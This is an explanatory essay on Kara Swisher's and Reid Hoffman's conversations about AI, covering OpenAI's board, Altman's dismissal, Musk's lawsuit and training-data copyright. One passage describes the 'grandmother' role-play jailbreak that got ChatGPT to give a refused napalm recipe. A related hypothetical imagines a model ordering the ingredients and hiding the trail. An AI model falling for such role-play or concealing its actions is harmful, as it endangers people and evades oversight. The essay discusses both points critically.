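# Kara Swisher's conversations with Reid Hoffman about AI optimism and risk

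## The two speakers and the record of their conversations

Kara Swisher is an American journalist who has covered the technology industry for more than three decades. Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded LinkedIn, the social network for professional contacts, and was an early funder of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They have held at least seven public conversations since 2017, on her podcasts, on his, and on stage. The earliest ones dealt mainly with social media and politics. Artificial intelligence became a main subject in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Since then they have discussed how much good AI will do, what it may do to elections and the press, whether its makers owe anything to the people whose work they use, and who should control the companies that build it.

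Both speakers have a financial interest in these conversations, because Hoffman has money in several of the companies they discuss and Swisher makes her living from interviews with people like him.

### Kara Swisher

Swisher started at the Washington Post and then moved to the Wall Street Journal. She worked in the Journal's San Francisco bureau and wrote its BoomTown column for many years, according to the Lind Initiative's speaker profile, *Kara Swisher*. She also co-founded the Journal's technology site, AllThingsD, and ran the D conference with her colleague Walt Mossberg, where they interviewed Bill Gates and Steve Jobs, among others. She then co-founded Recode, a technology news site with its own conference, Code, and interview podcast, Recode Decode. She also wrote opinion pieces for the New York Times and hosted the podcast Sway there, according to the Karsh Institute's *Kara Swisher*.

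Swisher's two most relevant current shows are *On with Kara Swisher*, where she conducts long interviews, and *Pivot*, a commentary show, begun in 2018, that she shares with the entrepreneur Scott Galloway. She is known for blunt follow-up questions. In *‘Podcasts are the NBA’*, a profile for the Associated Press, Sloan (2026) recalled an interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, broke into a sweat. Sloan also described her pressing the Democratic politician Pete Buttigieg on why he had taken so long to say that President Biden should not have run again. When Buttigieg answered that nobody had consulted him, she replied, "Sure, but you have eyes."

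Swisher calls her work "reported analysis". It is also a business that she partly owns. Galloway told Sloan that *Pivot* is in effect a joint venture between the two hosts and Vox Media, and that it would bring in $15 million to $20 million in 2026. Such shows depend on well-known guests who keep coming back, and some critics think she has grown too close to the people she covers.

### Reid Hoffman and his interests in AI

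Hoffman studied symbolic systems and cognitive science at Stanford. He sat on the board of the payments company PayPal when it began, and joined its management in 2000. LinkedIn went online in May 2003. In 2009 he became a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm, which buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Microsoft agreed to buy LinkedIn for $26.2 billion in 2016, and he joined Microsoft's board in March 2017.

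Hoffman got into AI through his friends. In a 2023 interview, Newcomer's *This Kicked Off With a Dinner With Elon Musk Years Ago*, he said it began at a dinner where Musk told him to get back into the field, which had been his major. He then went to see the heads of the main AI laboratories. When Musk and Sam Altman were setting up OpenAI, Hoffman agreed to take part on the condition that Musk stop using the word "robocalypse", which Hoffman thought was catchy and spread fear.

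His interests in AI companies have piled up since then:

| Date | Interest |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Among the first donors to OpenAI, then purely a charity |
| March 2017 | Joins the board of Microsoft, later OpenAI's largest backer |
| 2019 | Leads the investment in OpenAI's new commercial arm through his family foundation; also serves as a director of the charity, until March 2023 |
| March 2022 | Co-founds Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi, with Mustafa Suleyman |
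| May 2023 | Holds, together with Greylock, investments in at least 37 AI companies |
| March 2024 | Microsoft licenses Inflection's technology and hires most of its staff, in a deal reportedly worth $650 million |
| January 2025 | Co-founds Manas AI, a drug discovery company, with about $25 million in initial funding |
| June 2026 | Press and podcast accounts describe him as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic |

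The Inflection deal shows how tangled this can get. Hoffman was a director of the buyer and a co-founder of the seller.

Hoffman told Microsoft on 2 June 2026 that he would not stand for re-election to its board, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that American companies file when a director leaves. He stays until the annual shareholder meeting, which Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page puts on 8 December 2026, though many accounts of his Microsoft seat have the date wrong. He was therefore a director during every dated conversation with Swisher. Microsoft told investors that he had no disagreement with management, which Reuters' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board* (2026) repeated. Two weeks later, he explained his decision on a podcast, Pioneers of AI's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*. He said that Manas's software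 had begun to propose small molecules that its chemists found promising, and that he wanted to spend his time as a founder rather than "a governance person".

The report that he has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American rivals, comes from that same podcast, recorded on 17 June 2026. The host, Rana el Kaliouby, told him that he was an investor in both, and he answered her question without disputing this. He had corrected her at once when she said earlier that he had left Microsoft's board, so his silence about the investments is decent evidence that she was right. In *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, Fortune's article on the podcast, Lichtenberg (2026) also calls him an investor in both companies but doesn't give the size of either holding or the date of the Anthropic investment. Because the article is based on the podcast, it adds only a little independent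 support.

He argued then that people wrongly describe the two companies as being in a fight that only one can win, and that there is room for both. He may be right, but an owner of both would also like investors to believe this, and Lichtenberg pointed out that Hoffman has "a vested interest" in these positions. The same caution applies to much of what he has told Swisher about AI, because his optimism also favors his investments. That doesn't make him wrong, and he has been fairly open about most of these ties.

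### How OpenAI's nonprofit board was meant to control the company

OpenAI began as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of American tax law, which meant it had no shareholders. The directors of such a charity must serve its stated mission, which for OpenAI was AI that benefits humanity, and the law forbids insiders to use the charity to enrich themselves. But training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Hoffman told Newcomer that foundations write only tiny cheques for technology. So OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary that the charity's directors controlled. Investors could put money into the subsidiary and share in its profits up to a cap. If profit and mission conflicted, the directors were supposed to choose the mission, and the investors had no vote to remove them.

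Hoffman, who had just left OpenAI's board, said it had been diligent about keeping every control with the charity, and that OpenAI was still fundamentally a 501(c)(3). His interviewer, the journalist Eric Newcomer, was less sure, noting that Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board and that OpenAI had taken money from Tiger Global, an investment firm with no charitable purpose. Newcomer also asked about the small number of people in charge. Hoffman had complained of "Messiah complexes" in AI, meaning founders who each believe they alone must bring the technology to humanity, and had said that the better leaders try to share control with ten or fifteen other people. Newcomer replied that this sounded like oligarchy in place of dictatorship. Hoffman disliked the word but accepted part of the point. He said that small groups build things and that the safeguard is a board that takes its duty seriously.

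That is a candid account of the design's weakness. Shareholders can usually replace a bad board, but here almost everything depended on the judgment and independence of a few directors. At least one of them, Hoffman, had ties to the investors' side through both his foundation and Microsoft.

### The conversations

The date Swisher and Hoffman met is slightly unclear. Vox Media's description of their 2023 podcast, *Reid Hoffman Talks Trump, Thiel & AI*, says they have known each other since the 1990s, when he was "fresh off the sale of PayPal" and had not yet started LinkedIn. PayPal was sold to eBay in 2002, so either the decade or the occasion is wrong. Swisher told her colleague on that show that Hoffman was "one of the good ones".

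| Date | Occasion | Who questioned whom | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2017 (release) | Recode Decode, live in San Francisco | Swisher questioned Hoffman | Audio, 42 minutes; description |
| Undated, mid-2017 or later | Recode interview with Marc Andreessen | Swisher questioned both men | Audio; description |
| March 2023 | *On with Kara Swisher* | Swisher questioned Hoffman | Audio; description |
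| 7 March 2024 | Commonwealth Club, San Francisco | Both on stage | Live event |
| 15 May 2024 | *Possible*, Hoffman's podcast | Hoffman and Aria Finger questioned Swisher | Audio, 58 minutes; timed topic list; transcript on the show's site |
| 28 October 2024 (release) | Masters of Scale Summit, the event of another Hoffman podcast | Both on stage | Podcast episode |
| About the end of January 2025 | *Pivot* | Swisher's show, with Hoffman as guest | Podcast episode |

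The date of the Commonwealth Club event is a little less certain because City Arts & Lectures, another San Francisco series, had Swisher on stage with Altman the same day, though she may well have done both. The interview with Andreessen, a fellow venture capitalist, is undated. It took place in July 2017 or later, because Hoffman talks in it about Win the Future, a political project that started that month.

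The records also differ in what they can support. A publisher's description is good evidence of the subjects and of a speaker's main claim, but it is someone else's summary, usually written to attract listeners. The topic list for the podcast episode, Possible's *Kara Swisher on AI, media, and accountability* (2024), gives a start time for each subject, so readers can work out how long each one took. Misinformation, politics and whether AI training amounts to "stealing" took up about fifteen of the 58 minutes. The rest went to climate technology, the news business, TikTok and other matters. Hoffman's commercial interests were present even in the format, because *Possible* uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and Inflection's Pi as occasional contributors. Pi contributed to the Swisher episode, which won a Webby Award in 2025.

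### Before generative AI: social media and responsibility

The earliest conversation with a firm date took place in 2017, in front of an audience at a conference of the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Swisher and Hoffman discussed abuse and political attacks on social networks, a year after Donald Trump's first election. According to the published summary, Recode Decode's *How Reid Hoffman would fix social media* (2017), Hoffman argued that the people who work at Facebook and Twitter want to do the right thing but often move too slowly. He said the companies should report regularly on what they are doing to encourage "compassion, interaction [and] mutual understanding". He also told Swisher that Steve Huffman, the head of the discussion site Reddit, had persuaded him that anonymity could be good.

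This is a mild remedy. A regular public report might hurry well-meaning staff along if the problem is that they are slow, but it would do much less if the problem is the business model, because angry posts hold people's attention and attention sells advertising. The company would still write the report and choose what to measure. People take financial reports seriously partly because outside auditors check them and regulators can punish false ones. Hoffman's proposal, as Recode Decode summarised it, included neither audits nor penalties.

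In the joint interview, Andreessen was more combative than Hoffman. According to Recode, he disputed the idea that mainstream news outlets have a greater share of the truth than Breitbart News, a right-wing site. Hoffman talked about Win the Future, his effort to bring technology into progressive politics, and said it had raised "millions" of dollars. The interview took place well before ChatGPT existed, but it already covered AI and employment. Swisher asked the two investors what robots and self-driving vehicles would do to jobs, and they discussed why technological change might create entirely new industries.

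In these years Hoffman repeated the motto "with great power comes great responsibility" to several interviewers. MIT Media Lab's *Reid Hoffman* observed that he usually meant technology companies, though the line applied equally to his own wealth and influence. He also applied it to himself. Business Insider's *Billionaire LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman says his political activism is guided by "Spider-Man ethics"* reported that he saw political activism as an obligation. It put his spending on Democratic candidates and organisations since Trump took office at hundreds of millions of dollars. In the May 2019 New York Times interview *Reid Hoffman*, he gave the same reason for thinking that chief executives should be moral and political leaders while running their companies.

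As a rule for companies, the motto calls for the powerful to behave well but doesn't specify who decides whether they have, or what happens if they haven't. An executive who fully agrees with it can still oppose any particular law.

Hoffman also still had to decide how to treat powerful friends who used their influence for the other side. Peter Thiel, a colleague from PayPal and an early investor in LinkedIn, backed Trump, and Business Insider still described him as Hoffman's close friend. In the New York Times interview, Hoffman compared the PayPal group to the soldiers in the television series *Band of Brothers*, who went to war together and then headed in different directions. By 2023 he was putting a condition on such friendships, telling Newcomer that he keeps talking to people who are earnest about finding out what is true but no longer spends much time with some others from the PayPal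 years. When Newcomer suggested that some of Thiel's public views seemed insincere, Hoffman called that kind of insincerity "totally corrosive" and said he pushes people on it, including Thiel.

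## 2023: The case for AI optimism and the OpenAI board

Hoffman first spoke with Swisher at length about AI in March 2023, on *On with Kara Swisher*. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and Silicon Valley Bank, where many start-ups kept their cash, had just collapsed. Swisher asked him for the best case for several AI products and what worried him about AI. According to Vox Media, they also discussed the private pressure on Washington to resolve the bank crisis, Hoffman's donations to Joe Biden and other Democrats, and how his politics had affected his friendships with Thiel and Musk. New York magazine printed a condensed version under the headline "Reid Hoffman on Why AI Is Our Co-pilot".

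The episode covers all this in 43 minutes. Hoffman gave his reasons at greater length in two other interviews that season. He spoke with two business journalists in Fortune's *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (2023), and with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, who pushed him harder, in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023). The details below come from those two interviews unless otherwise noted.

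### AI as a co-pilot

Hoffman uses "co-pilot" to mean AI that assists a person at work and leaves that person in charge. In autumn 2022, he and Saam Motamedi, a partner at Greylock, predicted that every profession would have one within five years. He later narrowed this to "two to five years" in Greylock's *AI's Transformative Power*, which gives a range of late 2024 to late 2027. He told Fortune that by then the assistant would be somewhere between useful and essential.

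The word was also a brand. Microsoft called its AI products copilots, as he told Greenberg, while Inflection preferred "personal AIs".

Hoffman's book *Impromptu*, which came out the same month as the Swisher episode, was supposed to demonstrate the idea. He got access to GPT-4 in July or August 2022, when he was still on OpenAI's board and the public had not seen the model. He wrote the book with GPT-4 as co-author, as a "travelogue" through different areas of human life. He tested the model on light bulb jokes, which he regards as a kind of cultural haiku. In a passage that Greylock published, he asked it how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a light bulb. He noted that the answer got the job wrong, since inspectors don't do repairs, but caught a restaurant owner's frustration during a visit. Altman thought such a record was useful for safety too, and in Greylock's *Sam Altman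 & Reid Hoffman* he described Hoffman's detailed chronicle as the kind of data OpenAI needed.

Hoffman also had GPT-4 write personalised sections for people who received the book. One copy's music list included three songs that do not exist. He told Fortune that he had not checked the list because he didn't think the model would get that wrong. The mistake exposes a weakness in the co-pilot idea, since the person in charge has to know when to check, and fluent text gives few hints of error. Hoffman said that the model is wrong "with seeming vigor and strength". He expected developers to fix much of this, and advised using the models for general questions, such as what to ask before buying a company, rather than for facts.

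Hoffman's examples of how AI could amplify people came mostly from ordinary work. A marketing employee who spends 80% of the day filling in forms could leave the forms to AI. A teacher worried about cheating could ask ChatGPT for eight essays on Jane Austen and colonialism, give them to the class as examples of D-plus work, and tell the students to use ChatGPT to do better.

Hoffman asked listeners to imagine everyone at a company becoming ten times as productive. He argued that the company would keep its salespeople because it would rather have ten times the sales. Marketers would spend less time filling in forms, but rivals would still be competing for customers, so the budget would go to other tasks. He made an exception for customer service, where he expected one person to replace ten because companies see it as a pure cost. AI could then help those who lost their jobs retrain and find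 new ones. When the head of IBM linked AI to 30% of certain jobs, Hoffman suspected the company was using it as an excuse for layoffs it wanted anyway.

Greenberg pointed out that workers can be hurt even if a company's wage budget stays the same. For example, a factory could replace many labourers with robots and spend the same wages on a few expensive repairers. Hoffman agreed that there would be redistribution and "strain and pain". He added that the AI of 2023 mostly affected well-paid office work.

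Greenberg's other, more fundamental objection was that AI might amplify human work only for a short time. For a few years, the best chess player in the world was a human working with a machine, but the machines then improved until the human only made the team worse. Hoffman replied that chess is a narrow, abstract game that suits computers, and that GPT-4 was a savant, brilliant at some things and bad at planning. He thought that people with AI might outperform AI alone in a broad range of work, "maybe even forever", though he said this was not an article of faith. But he was reasoning from the weaknesses of one model, and developers work on fixing such weaknesses. If AI alone does come to outperform people working with it, its role as a co-pilot will have been temporary.

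### The case for speed

Hoffman bases his argument for moving fast on amplification. If AI gives people abilities they lack, withholding it does harm. He said there was a clear path to a medical assistant and a tutor on every smartphone, and that billions of people have no doctor or decent school. By this reasoning, each month of delay causes suffering.

The loss of benefits from delaying AI is a serious concern, and people who call for caution often overlook it. But a six-month delay loses only six months of benefits, while a bad enough mistake could do greater and longer-lasting harm. So the argument against delay works best if developers can find and repair harms as they go.

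Hoffman believed that developers can correct the faults in AI systems, and that they have to release the systems to do it. This approach, called iterative deployment, means releasing AI early and in steps, and correcting its faults as people use it. Greenberg brought up a trick then circulating. ChatGPT refused to give a recipe for napalm, but it complied when a user said that his late grandmother used to read him napalm recipes at bedtime and asked it to play her part. Hoffman argued that developers in a laboratory would not think of every such trick beforehand, and that they learn them "by deploying, measuring, learning and then improving". He added that anyone could already find napalm recipes through a search engine.

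Hoffman gave two further reasons for moving quickly. He said larger models had so far proved easier to align, or get to do what people want, a claim he rated as "a little bit better than a hypothesis, a little bit worse than a proof". He also argued that the leading companies cared about safety, so slowing them down would help competitors that didn't.

Greenberg accepted for the sake of argument that models may get easier to align as they grow, but he pointed out that the damage from a failure grows as well. A weak model repeats a recipe that is already online. A stronger one could help the user find the ingredients and fix what goes wrong, and one with access to internet accounts might order everything and hide the trail. Hoffman called this "a great point". Whether scale makes the world safer depends on which effect grows faster, and he offered no evidence on that.

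Hoffman directed his argument about who leads at the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not sign it. He told Greenberg that he had put a "simple syllogism" to friends who supported a pause: the people who care about society will stop, and the others will carry on and gain. This is a strong reply to a purely voluntary pause, but it doesn't address the letter's request that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. A legal ban would bind careless companies along with careful ones, at least within one country. Hoffman had a stake in or helped to direct every organisation he listed as having staff working on safety: Microsoft, OpenAI, Inflection and Adept.

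Hoffman's main worry was that bad actors would use AI to amplify crime or violence. He suspected that much of the other worry about AI was "people beating drums to be heard". When one of the Fortune hosts mentioned criminals who clone voices to steal money, he answered that an AI assistant on the victim's phone could warn of a possible fraud, and said this was a reason for the good side to build faster. Fortune (2023) reported in December that he also expected Russia and others to interfere in the coming American presidential election.

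Because of the same fear, he opposed releasing the most capable models openly, despite having spent about eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software. Once people can download a model, they can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody keeps a log of what they ask. Greenberg replied that open models would trail the leading ones by perhaps a year whatever the leading developers did. Hoffman said that was "full-stop correct", that society would have to live with some of it, and that better models could defend against worse ones.

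Hoffman was much less definite about machines that outthink people. He said that humans tend to believe stories, and that a vivid story about disaster is not evidence for it. But he also said that if AI ever began to improve itself radically, developers should proceed "very carefully", and perhaps not at all. He didn't explain who would decide, or how a company committed to staying ahead would know when to stop.

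### The objection from social media

Swisher distrusted the big technology companies but was not against AI itself. She had taught a seminar at the University of Chicago called "The Five Horsemen of the Techpocalypse", about Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, and she argued on the university's podcast, Big Brains, that people needed to think harder about what they had given up for the benefits of these companies. In a conversation from around the time she interviewed Altman about GPT-4, according to Podchaser's transcript, she played down most of the fears about AI and repeated a favourite line, that "everything that can be digitized will be digitized".

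Swisher's objection to releasing AI early and learning from its use rests on the history of social networks, which also launched early, grew fast and promised to fix problems as they appeared. Use did reveal the problems, but in Myanmar Facebook was slow to act despite having plenty of information. In 2018, years after campaigners there had begun to warn the company, it admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence.

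Swisher and Hoffman can agree that real use exposes faults no laboratory would find. They disagree about whether a company that finds a fault will correct it even when doing so is expensive. Hoffman told Swisher in 2017 that people at Facebook and Twitter meant well but moved too slowly, while she thinks their incentives matter more than their intentions.

The napalm trick is an easy case for Hoffman's side, because it embarrassed OpenAI and earned it nothing, so the company had every reason to fix it. Fixing social media's worst faults would have cost the companies advertising. Greenberg raised a problem closer to social media's when he described joining Facebook groups for people who were in love with their chatbots, even before ChatGPT existed. He worried that criminals would exploit such bonds, and Hoffman replied that developers should learn about attacks early and build defences. But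 that reply doesn't address a lonely user who can't stop talking to a chatbot, because no one is attacking him and the company may profit from his use. The problem was relevant to Hoffman because Inflection's own product, Pi, was a chatbot for personal conversation.

One of Hoffman's own examples also supports Swisher's argument. When Fortune asked him about the decline of respect for facts, he praised Twitter for putting a box around doubtful election claims, with a link to reliable information. He specified that he meant "Twitter pre-Elon", so the correction had depended on who owned the company.

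Outside rules would reduce that dependence, and Hoffman and Swisher had fairly similar views on them. Hoffman called Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI a "very good start", according to Fortune. Among other things, the order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Swisher focused more on the structure of the industry. In 2025 she told the digital rights group EFF that she wanted technology "not controlled by a small group of homogeneous people", with adequate regulation. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, about fifteen months after it was issued.

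### Why Hoffman left OpenAI's board

OpenAI also had an internal check, the charity's board. Hoffman gave up his seat there in early March 2023. He explained in a public post that Greylock was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, such as Tome, which made presentation software. He wrote that by leaving he could "put to rest any downstream potential issues" for both sides, as the Malay Mail (2023) reported from Reuters. He called himself OpenAI's "ally", and Altman replied that he looked forward to "much more collaboration", according to the Reuters reporter Jeffrey Dastin.

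In May he gave Fortune a fuller account. Start-ups kept asking him for special access to OpenAI, and as a director he had to tell them he couldn't help, which was awkward for an investor. In February he came to see this as a conflict. Altman told him that Hoffman could help OpenAI just as well from outside the board.

A less friendly account of Hoffman's departure from the board appeared on the news site Semafor on 19 November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Altman. *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that Altman had insisted Hoffman leave because of a conflict of interest with Inflection, which competed with OpenAI. Hoffman played down his role at Inflection and told people he had created it mainly to help Suleyman. Albergotti relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not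 respond.

The accounts differ mainly on how voluntary Hoffman's departure was. The conflicts were real whoever raised them, and Hoffman had already said in May that Altman took part in the decision. If Albergotti's sources were right, Altman had pushed out one of the people whose job was to supervise him. Because there was a respectable reason for the departure, this kind of removal is hard to guard against.

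Hoffman's public explanation also left out his largest conflict, his seat on Microsoft's board, which he kept. Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and NECN reported that the company would receive a share of the profits until it had recovered its investment. By December, Meyer (2023) was describing Hoffman's position at Inflection as a problem for Microsoft as well. *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* compared him with Andreessen, a Meta director who was also backing AI start-ups.

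Albergotti thought OpenAI should have kept Hoffman on its board anyway. He believed a start-up is better off with an experienced director who appears to have a conflict of interest than with an inexperienced one who doesn't, and that Hoffman had little reason to harm OpenAI to help Inflection. He suggested Hoffman might have had the stature to stop Altman's dismissal.

The board shrank from nine directors to six in the months after Hoffman left. Two of the six were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so the other four had a majority. If Hoffman alone had stayed, four votes would still have been a majority of seven, so he could have changed the outcome only by persuading one of the four. On the full board of nine, the four would have needed a fifth vote.

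### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no example. Brockman quit the same day. Swisher reported on the crisis almost hour by hour on X. Her sources that night described a conflict between the commercial side under Altman, which was moving fast, and those who wanted more caution. The sources put Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, at the centre of the conflict.

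Over the weekend OpenAI's executives negotiated for Altman's return. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, then offered to hire him. On Monday Swisher reported that 505 of about 700 employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign, and soon nearly all of them had, including Sutskever. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would come back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

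Hoffman was still puzzled two weeks later. "I still don't think we fully know," he said at a Wired conference, according to CNBC's *Ex-OpenAI director Reid Hoffman says we still don’t ‘fully know’*. He had been in touch with Altman but had not spoken with any of the board members, Newsio (2023) reported. He was also Altman's friend and a director of the company that had offered Altman a job, so his puzzlement is limited evidence about the board's reasons.

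In 2024, a law firm that OpenAI's new board had hired concluded that trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. This fits badly with what Swisher's sources had told her on the first night, although OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and members of a divided board can have different motives for the same vote. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, also said that year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

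If Toner is right, the directors were supposed to judge whether OpenAI was serving humanity, but the company didn't tell them about its most important product. They had the legal power for four of them to remove the head of a company worth more than $80 billion without asking any investor, but they could not make the staff stay. Employees were about to sell shares at a high price, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The directors also hadn't given a reason that might have won over anyone undecided.

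Hoffman's experience would probably have helped with that last part. He might have insisted on a proper explanation or talked the two sides out of a public fight. But he was close to Altman, sat on Microsoft's board and believed in moving fast, so he would have been less likely to act against the company's commercial interests when the charity's mission required it. Albergotti was asking for a steadier board, which is reasonable for a start-up, but OpenAI's founders had promised the public a board that would overrule the company when necessary.

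## 2024: Accountability, training data, antitrust and political money

In March 2024, Swisher was touring with her new memoir, *Burn Book*. Hoffman interviewed her about it on 7 March at the Commonwealth Club, a public forum in San Francisco, and Altman interviewed her that evening at a theatre in the city. City Arts & Lectures published a transcript of the Altman talk, *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024), which covers the book, AI and a lawsuit Musk had just filed against OpenAI. The transcript is good evidence of what Swisher was arguing on the tour, but not of how Hoffman responded.

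### *Burn Book* and the book tour

Swisher told Altman that if the book had a theme, it was the industry's lack of accountability and forethought. The book's first line is "So it was capitalism after all." It bothered her that founders claimed to be changing the world, and that many had come to believe it, though she had no objection to people getting rich. She said nobody would believe a banker who claimed to be working for world peace.

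Her best example was Google. When the company was trying to buy or control Yahoo, she thought 97% of the search market was too much for anyone, and wrote that at least Microsoft knew they were thugs. One of Google's founders, probably Larry Page, called her, hurt, and kept saying that he and his colleagues were nice people. She told him she wasn't talking about him, but that a bad person would eventually come to run a company with that much power.

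This argument works even if Hoffman was right in 2017 that people at Facebook and Twitter meant well, because good intentions last only as long as the people who have them stay in charge. Swisher made a related point about Zuckerberg, who liked to talk about "community" although his shares gave him full control, so nobody could fire him. She reminded Altman that his board could fire him and had done so. But he was back within a week, so the power to fire a chief executive may not provide much accountability either.

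She had also become less impressed by the drama at OpenAI. In November her sources had described a fight between people who wanted to move fast and people who wanted more caution. By March she still thought those differences were real, but she called the affair an ordinary power struggle on a board that had become too small and lost its balance. She recalled someone on the cautious side telling her that humanity was doomed unless she helped stop Altman, which sounded to her like the plot of *The Terminator*. She may be right about the motives, but calling it a power struggle doesn't settle whether the directors were wrong, because directors of a charity have a duty to overrule its chief executive when the mission requires it.

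Swisher ranked AI alongside the creation of the internet and well above the iPhone. She expected it to affect office workers most, because companies "cannot resist being efficient", and said she would worry if she were a junior lawyer. Hoffman had expected companies to cut jobs in customer service but not in sales, so the extent of job losses would depend largely on how many jobs resemble customer service and how many resemble sales.

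Swisher quoted the French theorist Paul Virilio, who wrote that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and asked why the industry had built so few lighthouses. She gave the example of New York's first trolleys, which kept running people over until the city raised them above the street. She accepted that the problems with new technologies usually get fixed this way, which is close to Hoffman's case for releasing AI early and correcting it, but she objected that people get hurt in the meantime.

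Swisher thinks the tech industry escapes accountability, yet she had its leaders interview her about it on her book tour. This is open to an obvious objection, because their fame helped her sell books and they got to ask the questions. Vox Media's *How did Kara Scoop OpenAI, and More on Burn Book* advertised the tour as conversations with "some of the most influential names in tech". Altman was the central figure in the biggest story she had covered in years, and Hoffman was an old acquaintance with a long list of AI investments.

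Swisher's description of her job suggests how she would answer. She told Altman that reporters should do their homework, be fair and have a point of view that they don't hide. She quoted the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour's rule, "Be truthful, not neutral", and admitted that charm is part of the work. By this standard, she can share a stage with anyone as long as she says what she thinks.

To a fair extent she did. She asked Altman whether he was raising $7 trillion, and when he answered with a question, she made him say no. When he promised "unbelievable prosperity", she asked what that meant. But she also told him that he did a pretty good job of keeping the dangers in view, and that she hoped OpenAI would be the Google of this century and not the Netscape. When she asked how his copyright disputes were going, he said "Fine", and she answered the question herself. As the interviewer, he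 had no obligation to say more, which seems to me a bigger problem with the tour than any softness on her part.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk had sued OpenAI about a week before these events. He said its founders had agreed to run it as a charity for the good of humanity, and that Altman and Brockman had broken the agreement by turning it into a business. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused the two men of pursuing profit without telling him, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

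Swisher told Altman that the suit was "nonsense", and the dozen lawyers she had spoken to agreed. She said there was no contract. In her account, Musk had demanded full control of OpenAI, failed to get it and left with his money, without realising that "you had Reid Hoffman in the corner with a lot of money". So Hoffman was hardly neutral about the case. He had helped to replace Musk's funding, had led the investment in the commercial arm that Musk was attacking, and was a director of Microsoft, which Musk accused of aiding the breach.

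Musk dropped this first suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court two months later. By the trial in spring 2026, his main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of money given for a charitable purpose. Neither depends on an ordinary contract, so the objection Swisher had heard from her lawyers no longer covered the whole case. Ruwitch (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

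Musk lost on 18 May 2026. After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she told the court substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also accused the judge of using the jury as a fig leaf.

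Swisher had predicted that the suit would go away, and so far she is right, although it took more than two years. Her word "nonsense" was less accurate. Judges normally dismiss claims with no legal basis before trial, but this case reached a jury. The jurors also did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so the court left open whether the founders had kept their promise to the public.

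### Whether training on published work is "stealing"

Two months after the tour stop, on 15 May 2024, Swisher was a guest on Hoffman's podcast *Possible*. They spent almost seven minutes on a topic the podcast lists as "Is AI training 'stealing'?" A lawsuit prompted the discussion. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT and other products. Both speakers had ties to the dispute. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and had helped to fund OpenAI, and Swisher was an author and a former Times columnist.

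"He's gonna have to pay them," Swisher had already said of OpenAI and the copyright owners while on stage with Altman. She compared the situation to what had happened with YouTube, and expected the owners to think the payment too small and Altman to think it too large.

When Swisher's *Burn Book* came out, dozens of imitations appeared beside it on Amazon, with invented pictures of her on the covers and badly written text that mashed up her work. She suspected that someone had produced them with a chatbot, and she wrote to Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, to ask what he was doing with her intellectual property.

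The fake books are a good example of harm to an author, but they are a slightly different problem from training. Even if an AI developer had paid Swisher and the other authors for every book its model learned from, a swindler could still have used the model to flood Amazon with imitations.

OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American legal rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including whether the new use transforms the original and whether it damages the market for it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group supporting OpenAI, argued that developers copy works to analyse them, not to read or distribute them. On this view, a model that learns from a newspaper is not a substitute for it. Hoffman's investments depend heavily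 on courts accepting something like this argument.

The news organisations answer that the companies want a world in which they can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Some copyright owners also rely on market dilution, the theory that cheap AI output can ruin the market for human work even when none of it copies a particular book or article. If courts accept this theory, the fake Swisher books would become relevant to the argument about training after all, because they show how quickly large amounts of AI output can appear alongside an original.

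The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two sides in October 2026. Rijo reported that it considered ChatGPT's training likely to be fair use, but not the chatbot's fetching of web pages and reproducing them in its answers. This distinction seems sensible, since a reader who gets the article from the chatbot has little reason to visit the publisher.

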